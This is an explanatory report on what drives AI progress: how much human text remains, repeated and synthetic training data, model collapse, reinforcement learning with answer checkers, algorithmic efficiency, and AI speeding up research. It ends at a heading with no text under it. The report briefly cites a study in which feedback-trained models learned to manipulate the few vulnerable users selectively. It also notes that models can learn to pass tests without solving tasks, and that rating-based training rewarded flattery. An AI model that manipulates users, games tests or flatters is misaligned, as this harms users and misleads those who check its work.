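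Averages can hide this kind of failure. In experiments with simulated users, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win positive feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

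## Can models make their own training data?

Models can make useful training data, especially in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Developers want such data because they may run short of human-written text around the end of the decade, and training on the same text again helps only up to a point. Models trained repeatedly on unchecked output from earlier models get worse. Keeping the original human text in the mix seems to prevent that decline from growing without limit, though some loss may remain.

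### How much human text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text exists, and revised their figures in 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they reached a median of 510 trillion, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

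Much of this text is too low in quality to use. The researchers judged that developers could train on 10–40% of it without much harm to performance, and that training on the same text several times could be as useful as having up to five times as much text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same study, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

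In 2024 the largest known datasets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. This would happen a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

Published datasets have since grown more slowly than that. The figures below come from Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), DeepSeek (2026) and the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which collects developers' own reports.

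| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | about 34 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

If training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from the size of Llama 3.1's, they would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by July 2026. Datasets of that size may exist, since not all developers publish their dataset sizes. OpenAI and Google did not publish them for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

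If the largest datasets now have 40 trillion tokens and start growing 2.4-fold a year again, they will reach 100 trillion around the end of 2027, 300 trillion in early 2029 and 1,000 trillion in the second half of 2030. Epoch AI also gives a faster growth rate of 3.7-fold a year, which would move the central date, for 300 trillion tokens, to mid-2028. The original forecast has therefore held up fairly well. Stanford HAI's 2026 report still cites the range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

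The best text runs short much sooner. In its 30-trillion-token main training run, Microsoft used its general web text only 0.55 times on average, so much of it went unused, but it used its code about twice and its 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics 5.28 times.

Private text could add to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and no single company has all the data.

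### Training on the same text again

One pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating data for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as using fresh data, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). Gains remained meaningful until about the 16th epoch and ended at around the 40th.

Their formula assumes that each pass is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. In the version used by Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, it is:

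effective data = U × [1 + k(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))]

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of passes, and k sets how slowly repeats lose their value. For a model with 100 unique tokens per parameter, Huang and colleagues estimate k at 14.6, which gives:

| Passes over the data | Worth in passes over fresh data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.4 |
| 40 | 14.6 |
| No limit | 15.6 |

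The researchers trained for at most four passes, so the lower rows are extrapolations. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because the formula doesn't allow for a model getting worse.

Models get worse when they train on the same data too many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. The models overfitted after too many passes over the text. Making them larger eventually hurt too, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

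The researchers solved this with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, at up to 30 times its usual strength. Larger models then once again did better than smaller ones, and the loss approached a limit of 3.43 as size increased. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.27, perhaps because each model picks up different patterns in the same text. Combining the two methods gave a limit that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match.

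Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but the researchers could avoid most of it by training one model to imitate a group of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit. They also expect the savings to persist with larger datasets, although their 200 million tokens is less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek used.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added an overfitting penalty to the usual scaling law. Under their law, after a certain number of passes over the data, extra compute is better used on a larger model than on more passes. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%.

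Changing a model's design can also reduce the amount of data it needs. Huang and colleagues took the output of a model's last layer for each token and fed it into the input for the next token. In the best case, the model needed 47% less unique data to reach the same loss, but used 20–27% more compute per training token. The largest model they tested had 778 million parameters.

If demand for data grows 2.4-fold a year, a one-time improvement that cuts the data needed to a fifth would delay the shortage by less than two years, though continued improvements could keep delaying it. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data as a possible bottleneck, but cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

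### Writing and rewriting text

Models write far more cheaply than people. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, which comes to about half as many words a year.

One way to make synthetic data is to have a model write or rewrite text and then filter the results. For its Nemotron 3 Nano model, Nvidia had another language model rewrite fairly good web pages using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, and rewritten web pages another 15%. For code, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding summaries, tests and translations into other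 programming languages. It found that synthetic code could complement real code, especially for smaller models.

Rewriting probably helps because a model learns a fact better from several phrasings than from one sentence repeated word for word. It can also pass a large model's knowledge on to a smaller one. But it can't add facts about the world that neither the source text nor the model doing the rewriting contained.

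An extreme case is SYNTH, a dataset generated from just 50,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that small models trained on it got the best scores for their size on a test of factual accuracy, with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than their competitors. When asked about subjects outside those articles, one of these models declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. The training taught the model to recognise when it lacked the knowledge to answer, but couldn't supply that knowledge.

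Synthetic text isn't essential for a strong model. Microsoft used none in the main training of MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data. The company says the model is competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks. Microsoft also argues that abilities copied from another model are less robust.

An experiment by Microsoft AI also suggests that results from small models may not hold in larger ones. Its researchers compared two mixes of training data, one of which relied more on two high-quality but repetitive sources of science text. That mix gave better science results in small models. When the researchers trained larger models on about 20 trillion tokens, the same mix led at first but fell behind midway through training. They suspect that the repetitive text lacked the variety a large model needs. Many versions of the same 50,000 articles could also lack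 that variety.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, quality fell much less.

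Researchers call this decline model collapse. Rare information disappears first. Suppose one article in 1,000 mentions a certain bird. Even if a model has learned that rate exactly, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 articles it writes will mention the bird. A model trained only on those articles can't learn about the bird, and neither can later models trained only on its output. If the developer keeps the original articles in the training data, later models can still learn about it.

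In their harshest test, Shumailov and colleagues discarded all the earlier data in each round, which developers have little reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. In models of language, images and molecules, errors kept growing when new data replaced the old, but levelled off when the data accumulated.

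For linear regression, the difference has a simple formula. If each dataset replaces the last, the error from random sampling after n generations is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the multiple is at most:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times as large with replacement but at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to many other statistical models. The result holds even though the share of real data approaches zero.

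*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It found that a model trained on a mix of real and synthetic data generally performs worse than one trained on the real data alone, unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. The harm could be greater for larger models when the synthetic data differed substantially from the real data.

The two results apply to different situations. *Strong Model Collapse* kept the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaced a real one. A developer who has run out of real text would add synthetic examples to the real ones. The studies also define failure differently, and *Position* (2025) tries to clear up the resulting confusion. A lasting loss of accuracy is much less serious than an error that grows without limit. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends keeping plenty of real data in either case.

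Models such as Phi-4 show that a developer can use a lot of synthetic text without obvious collapse. They are weaker evidence about what would happen after ten generations of such training. But developers filter their synthetic data, while the basic collapse experiments feed all of a model's output back into training.

### Learning from checked answers

The other way to make data is to let a model attempt problems and check its answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. It needed no records of human games, because the rules determined who had won.

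Reasoning models learn mathematics and programming in a similar way, through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries something and receives a score. One cycle works roughly like this:

1. A person or program supplies a problem with a checkable answer, such as an equation or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several different solutions, say 16.
3. A checker gives each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose four are right.
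4. The training software subtracts the average score of 0.25, leaving 0.75 for each right solution and −0.25 for each wrong one.
5. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
6. The cycle starts again with another problem.

DeepSeek used a version of this method, called GRPO, for its V4 models. It trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them.

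The new information in this cycle comes from the checker. The model could already produce all 16 solutions, but it couldn't reliably identify the four correct ones. If the developer trained it on all 16 without checking them, it would still be right only about a quarter of the time.

Information theory can measure how much the checker adds. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the average information in each verdict is:

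−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A verdict carries one bit of information on average when the model succeeds half the time, 0.81 bits when it succeeds 25% of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. If the model always succeeds or always fails, the verdict carries no information. Every score then equals the average, so step 4 leaves only zeros and the model learns nothing.

A developer therefore needs problems that the model can solve only some of the time. As the model improves, some problems that were too hard become useful, which strengthens the loop. Others become too easy, which weakens it, so developers have to keep finding or making harder ones. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large-scale system for generating tasks for AI agents, with training in both real and simulated environments.

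### The returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance rises with the compute spent on this training. Every 100 training steps, they had the model make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The share of correct attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

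C is the compute used and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the model approaches, M is the compute at which it has made half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with M = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
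| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

A forecaster who saw only the first three rows would probably expect 73% in the last one.

This problem arises with real models too. Some developers use a log-linear law instead, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Microsoft AI reports such gains over thousands of training steps. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both laws fit its measurements almost perfectly, because gains usually flatten only after more training than most developers can afford. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning.

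A log-linear rise can't last for ever, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. The rate may level off below that, and model size matters a lot to where it does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that a much larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller one used. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total.

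A better starting model therefore gains more from the same training, which strengthens the feedback loop between model generations. But the test problems resembled the training problems, so these curves don't show how well the skills carry over to other work.

### Why checkable fields gain most

Hard problems need a very accurate checker. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, it accepts 50 right ones and about 48 wrong ones, so almost half of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, that share would fall to about 2%. Software that compares a number with a known answer or checks a formal proof can be this accurate. Tests for computer programs are less complete, and a model may learn to pass them without solving the task.

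For an essay or business plan, a developer has to rely on people's ratings or on another model that predicts them. These are slower or less reliable, and both can reward flattery, as happened with GPT-4o. Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data was promising for mathematics, programming and games, but were unsure whether the benefits would extend to fields where checking is harder.

The speed of checking also matters. A computer can check thousands of solutions to a mathematics problem in an hour, but the outcome of a sales forecast or a loan takes weeks or years to arrive. A shop can test its model on past sales in the meantime, but it has only a fixed amount of sales history.

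## How fast do algorithms improve, and do the gains depend on scale?

By most estimates, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls several-fold a year, though central estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold. Many of the largest gains appear only in large training runs, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly if developers stopped adding compute. Some of the gains that researchers attribute to better algorithms come from better data, and some kinds of improvement are already close to their limits.

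### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Suppose an old training method needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain loss, and a new method needs 10²⁴. The new method uses a third of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Researchers call this a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

Developers rarely train the same model with old and new methods, so researchers usually compare published models that differ in both method and compute. Suppose this year's model used five times as much compute as last year's, and last year's method would have needed 20 times last year's compute to match it. Compute accounts for a factor of five, and researchers credit the remaining factor of four to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. The factor credited to algorithms therefore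 includes everything else that affects the comparison, such as better data and errors in the compute estimates.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied this idea to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. The researchers added time to the usual scaling law:

loss = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the rates at which each parameter and each training token become more useful. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate g + h. In the preferred fit, which left out the floor E, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), so efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year.

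A simpler method is to choose a level of capability and track the least training compute used to reach it. Few models with similar scores have known training compute, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

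### Estimates of the yearly gain

Whitfill and colleagues inferred the rate of algorithmic progress from the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, known as their time horizon. Round numbers roughly reproduce their result. Time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.45 with respect to effective compute, that growth requires 14 times as much effective compute each year. Actual compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a 3.5-fold annual gain from algorithms.

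Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gave a higher best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). This estimate covers all stages of training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Ho based it partly on the research behind the ECI, which gave estimates of 6-, 10- or 20-fold depending on the method.

Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

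| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Reaching GPT-2's loss | 2.5-fold | |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss after pretraining | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, updated) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon of AI agents | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Capability, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

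The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. A study of pretraining loss covers only the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses improvements from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Capability estimates usually rely on benchmarks, and developers choose data and methods that raise benchmark scores.

The 2024 estimate is also statistically uncertain. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If companies with more compute also had better methods, the study may not have separated the effects of the two. Ho acknowledges Parker Whitfill's critique, which found that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate. Little public data exists on the compute used to train models since 2024, when reinforcement learning became important.

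### Gains that appear only at large scale

If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs have a lot in common. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer the explanation that a few changes in method save more compute in larger training runs.

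They first ran ablations, experiments that remove one feature of a model at a time to measure its contribution. In small models, most features had a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2. All the tested features together had a gain of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test brought the total to less than 100, whereas extending the 2024 study's trend over about a decade gives 22,000.

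The researchers then compared two designs at different sizes. An LSTM, the leading design before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can use all the earlier tokens directly. The reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for transformers. If a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match that reduction in loss, so the transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold.

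A change in how developers divided compute between model size and data also mattered more at large scale. Under a rule published in 2020, developers with ten times as much compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. The two rules work about equally well in small runs, but the older one wastes more compute as runs get larger.

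Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| From the 2020 rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from algorithms might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years. A small laboratory may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

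Because gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Suppose developers adopt mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token, and then invent nothing more. If training compute keeps growing on trend, the models' efficiency will seem to rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but will stay at twice that of ordinary transformers, the gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume.

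That twofold estimate may be too low for large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that puts the gain from mixture-of-experts models at 7-fold for 10²² operations and another that puts it at 20-fold for 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute.

The exact size of these effects is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360, but the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning, which Forethought thinks probably depends on scale too, because a model must already solve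 some problems before it can learn from its successes.

### Why algorithms may need more compute

If a method helps only large models, a developer needs more compute to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 20 as well would increase capability to 400. In the ordinary model, where capability is A × T, the better algorithms would have helped even without more compute.

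Compute also helps researchers discover such methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so it seemed to offer little. It became valuable as models grew. Josephson's team also tested three improvements that work at small scale. Together they gave a gain of about 3.5 on a 165-million-parameter model, while the team estimated from a literature review that the transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 in large models.

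Researchers can find some good ideas without a full-size run. Davidson objected earlier that they can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed as each company's largest runs became rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago.

Past progress may also have depended on compute because developers expected to have more of it. A company planning a much larger model has good reason to look for methods that work at that size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some universities already do. The historical record can't show how much progress they would make, because compute has been growing throughout.

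### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence makes algorithmic progress look faster than it would be with fixed compute, but argues that the difference is small. Comparing today's models with LSTMs greatly exaggerates progress because compute has grown so much in between. But Davidson guesses that AI companies compare new methods with ones only a few months old, and compute grows much less in that time.

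The argument uses an invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It can compare the two years' methods at either scale:

| Compute given to the 2026 method | Compute the 2025 method needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ (2026 scale) | 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| 10²⁵ (2025 scale) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

A company would naturally make the first calculation, but the second better measures progress with fixed compute. In this example, the first calculation overstates the logarithmic growth rate by about 30%. More frequent comparisons would reduce the error, because compute would grow less between them.

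This is a good reason not to apply the full Gundlach correction to a company's internal figures. It is a weaker reason for public estimates, because many of them compare models released years apart. Forethought used the first version of the Gundlach paper to calculate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew along its actual path, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Davidson's reply also leaves open whether researchers would keep finding new methods as quickly if their compute stopped growing.

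Companies could show how large the error is by publishing both calculations for several generations of models. They would need to train each new method at the previous generation's scale, which in Davidson's example takes a third of the new model's compute. Tests at several smaller scales would show how quickly the gains shrink.

### Better algorithms or better data?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that recent gains credited to algorithms came mostly from data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite a nearly identical design and training method. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions that resemble benchmark tasks. Millidge makes an exception for reinforcement learning, though it too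 depends on good training problems.

The essay offers little direct evidence but proposes a test that would train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a similar experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, used up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for newer designs.

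Changing both together gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap, as they did in the Gundlach ablations.

These results support Millidge for small models since 2019, but not for the whole history of language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on the same web text, so better data can't explain any of their 3,360-fold gain. The 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times larger. Even if better data explained the whole difference, it would account for only about a fifth of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The switch to transformers came before the period that Patel and Han studied, so that change in design may have mattered most before 2019 and better data since then.

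Data may also explain part of the gap between the threefold and tenfold estimates. Training on exam-style questions improves a model's benchmark scores much more than its predictions of Wikipedia text, which fits with the higher estimates from benchmarks. However, those estimates also include other improvements in later training.

Some gains from data depend on extra compute that isn't counted. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT could not have learned from BERT without it. The same applies when a large model writes synthetic data for a smaller one.

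Large models may gain less from careful data selection. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity for useless text, while a large one can learn from a bigger and messier dataset. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt when compute was high enough. Microsoft AI's science data helped small models but not larger ones, which is another reason to be wary of extrapolating from small experiments.

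The same experiment probably undervalues better designs, because many of them make large runs possible instead of saving compute in small ones. Some also add abilities, such as handling long texts. The original transformer could in principle read very long texts, but its memory needs made this impractical, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains. Multi-query attention solved the memory problem but reduced quality somewhat, and later methods recovered most of the loss. A comparison on short texts would miss most of the benefit.

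### Which improvements have a ceiling

Some improvements can't continue for long, however good the researchers are. Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel (a low-level program that carries out a calculation on a chip) already running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

An improvement to one part of training also has a ceiling set by the rest. If that part takes a share s of the total compute and becomes k times as efficient, the overall gain is:

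1/(1 − s + s/k)

With s = 0.5, making the part ten times as efficient gives an overall gain of 1.8. The overall gain can't exceed 2, however efficient the part becomes, so further progress eventually has to come from the other half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect that AI could bring a temporary spurt of progress if it is good at improving only some parts of training.

The gains from filtering a fixed collection of web pages are also limited, because a developer eventually runs out of bad pages to remove. New data sources and new kinds of training problems can raise that limit, but each takes work to produce.

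Methods that change how many operations a task requires have no such obvious limit. Between 1988 and 1995, software for linear programming, a common type of planning problem, became more than 1,000 times faster. The compute needed to match a leading image-recognition model of 2012 fell 44-fold by 2019. Training a model as good as GPT-2 must require some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows what it is, and a 700-fold reduction has not reached it.

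The next improvement may still be expensive. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The researchers estimated from interviews with contributors that each further 1% speed-up took roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that price, doubling the speed would take about 70 steps and cost about $175,000, but the cost of each step is likely to rise as contributors use up the easier ideas.

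## Do models speed up the research that improves them?

Models probably speed up the research at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from the public. OpenAI's researchers delegate more and more work to AI agents, but it is unclear how much faster the company's models improve as a result. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly.

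### Faster coding and faster research

Speeding up one part of a research project has a limited effect on the whole, as with training. Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project writing code and the rest choosing an idea, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. If an AI agent makes the coding ten times as fast, the researcher completes 1.8 times as many projects. If half of the extra projects test ideas that weren't worth trying, useful research grows only 1.4-fold. The pace of model improvement may increase even less, because models also improve through larger training runs, which faster coding does not provide.

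A company could therefore correctly report a tenfold gain in coding speed, a 1.4-fold gain in research and a smaller gain in model progress.

The amount of code can also grow much faster than the amount of finished software. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

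### How well people judge their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects that they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

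AI agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The misjudgement is still relevant because the developers had just done the work and were wrong about whether AI had helped at all. METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the remaining tasks were probably ones where AI helped less.

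Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence of how much its models help. In a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR concluded that one of these surveys revealed little about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and cited its own research on how poorly people answer such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to define more precisely what its staff were estimating, and suggests that a third party question employees and managers.

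By October 2026, staff gave a much higher figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even an accurate answer to such a question can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to make a chart that would have taken a researcher two hours. The researcher can truthfully report a 12-fold speed-up. But if the chart wasn't worth two hours of work, the researcher would not have made it by hand, so the agent has not saved two hours.

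### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for researchers' total output. The analysis is Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagree with it.

Kwa estimates the researcher uplift, which is how much faster researchers would have to do everything, without AI, to achieve as much as they do with it. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that:

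value of research = √(code × other work)

If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, the value of research grows by √8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that code can replace other research work to a moderate extent. A researcher might, for example, test ten ideas quickly instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. Solving Kwa's general model for three values gives:

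| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

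If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could at most double their output by having AI write the code and spending all their time on the other work. They could not then use eight times as much code, so either code can partly replace other work or much of the new code is of little use.

The second possibility, that AI uses more lines to do the same job, is the main weakness of the analysis. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that around half of the code might have very little value. Under those assumptions, useful code would have grown 2.7-fold and the uplift would be 1.6.

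Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the second quarter. Newer models would have to be much wordier than those of late 2025 to explain the later rise. Researchers may also be writing too much code because AI has made it easy or enjoyable, which is harder to rule out. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

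Research also needs compute for experiments, so research speeds up by less than the researchers do. Kwa uses a rough formula in which research speed is proportional to researcher uplift raised to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates with great uncertainty that a doubling of Anthropic's overall progress corresponds to an uplift of about ten.

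### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

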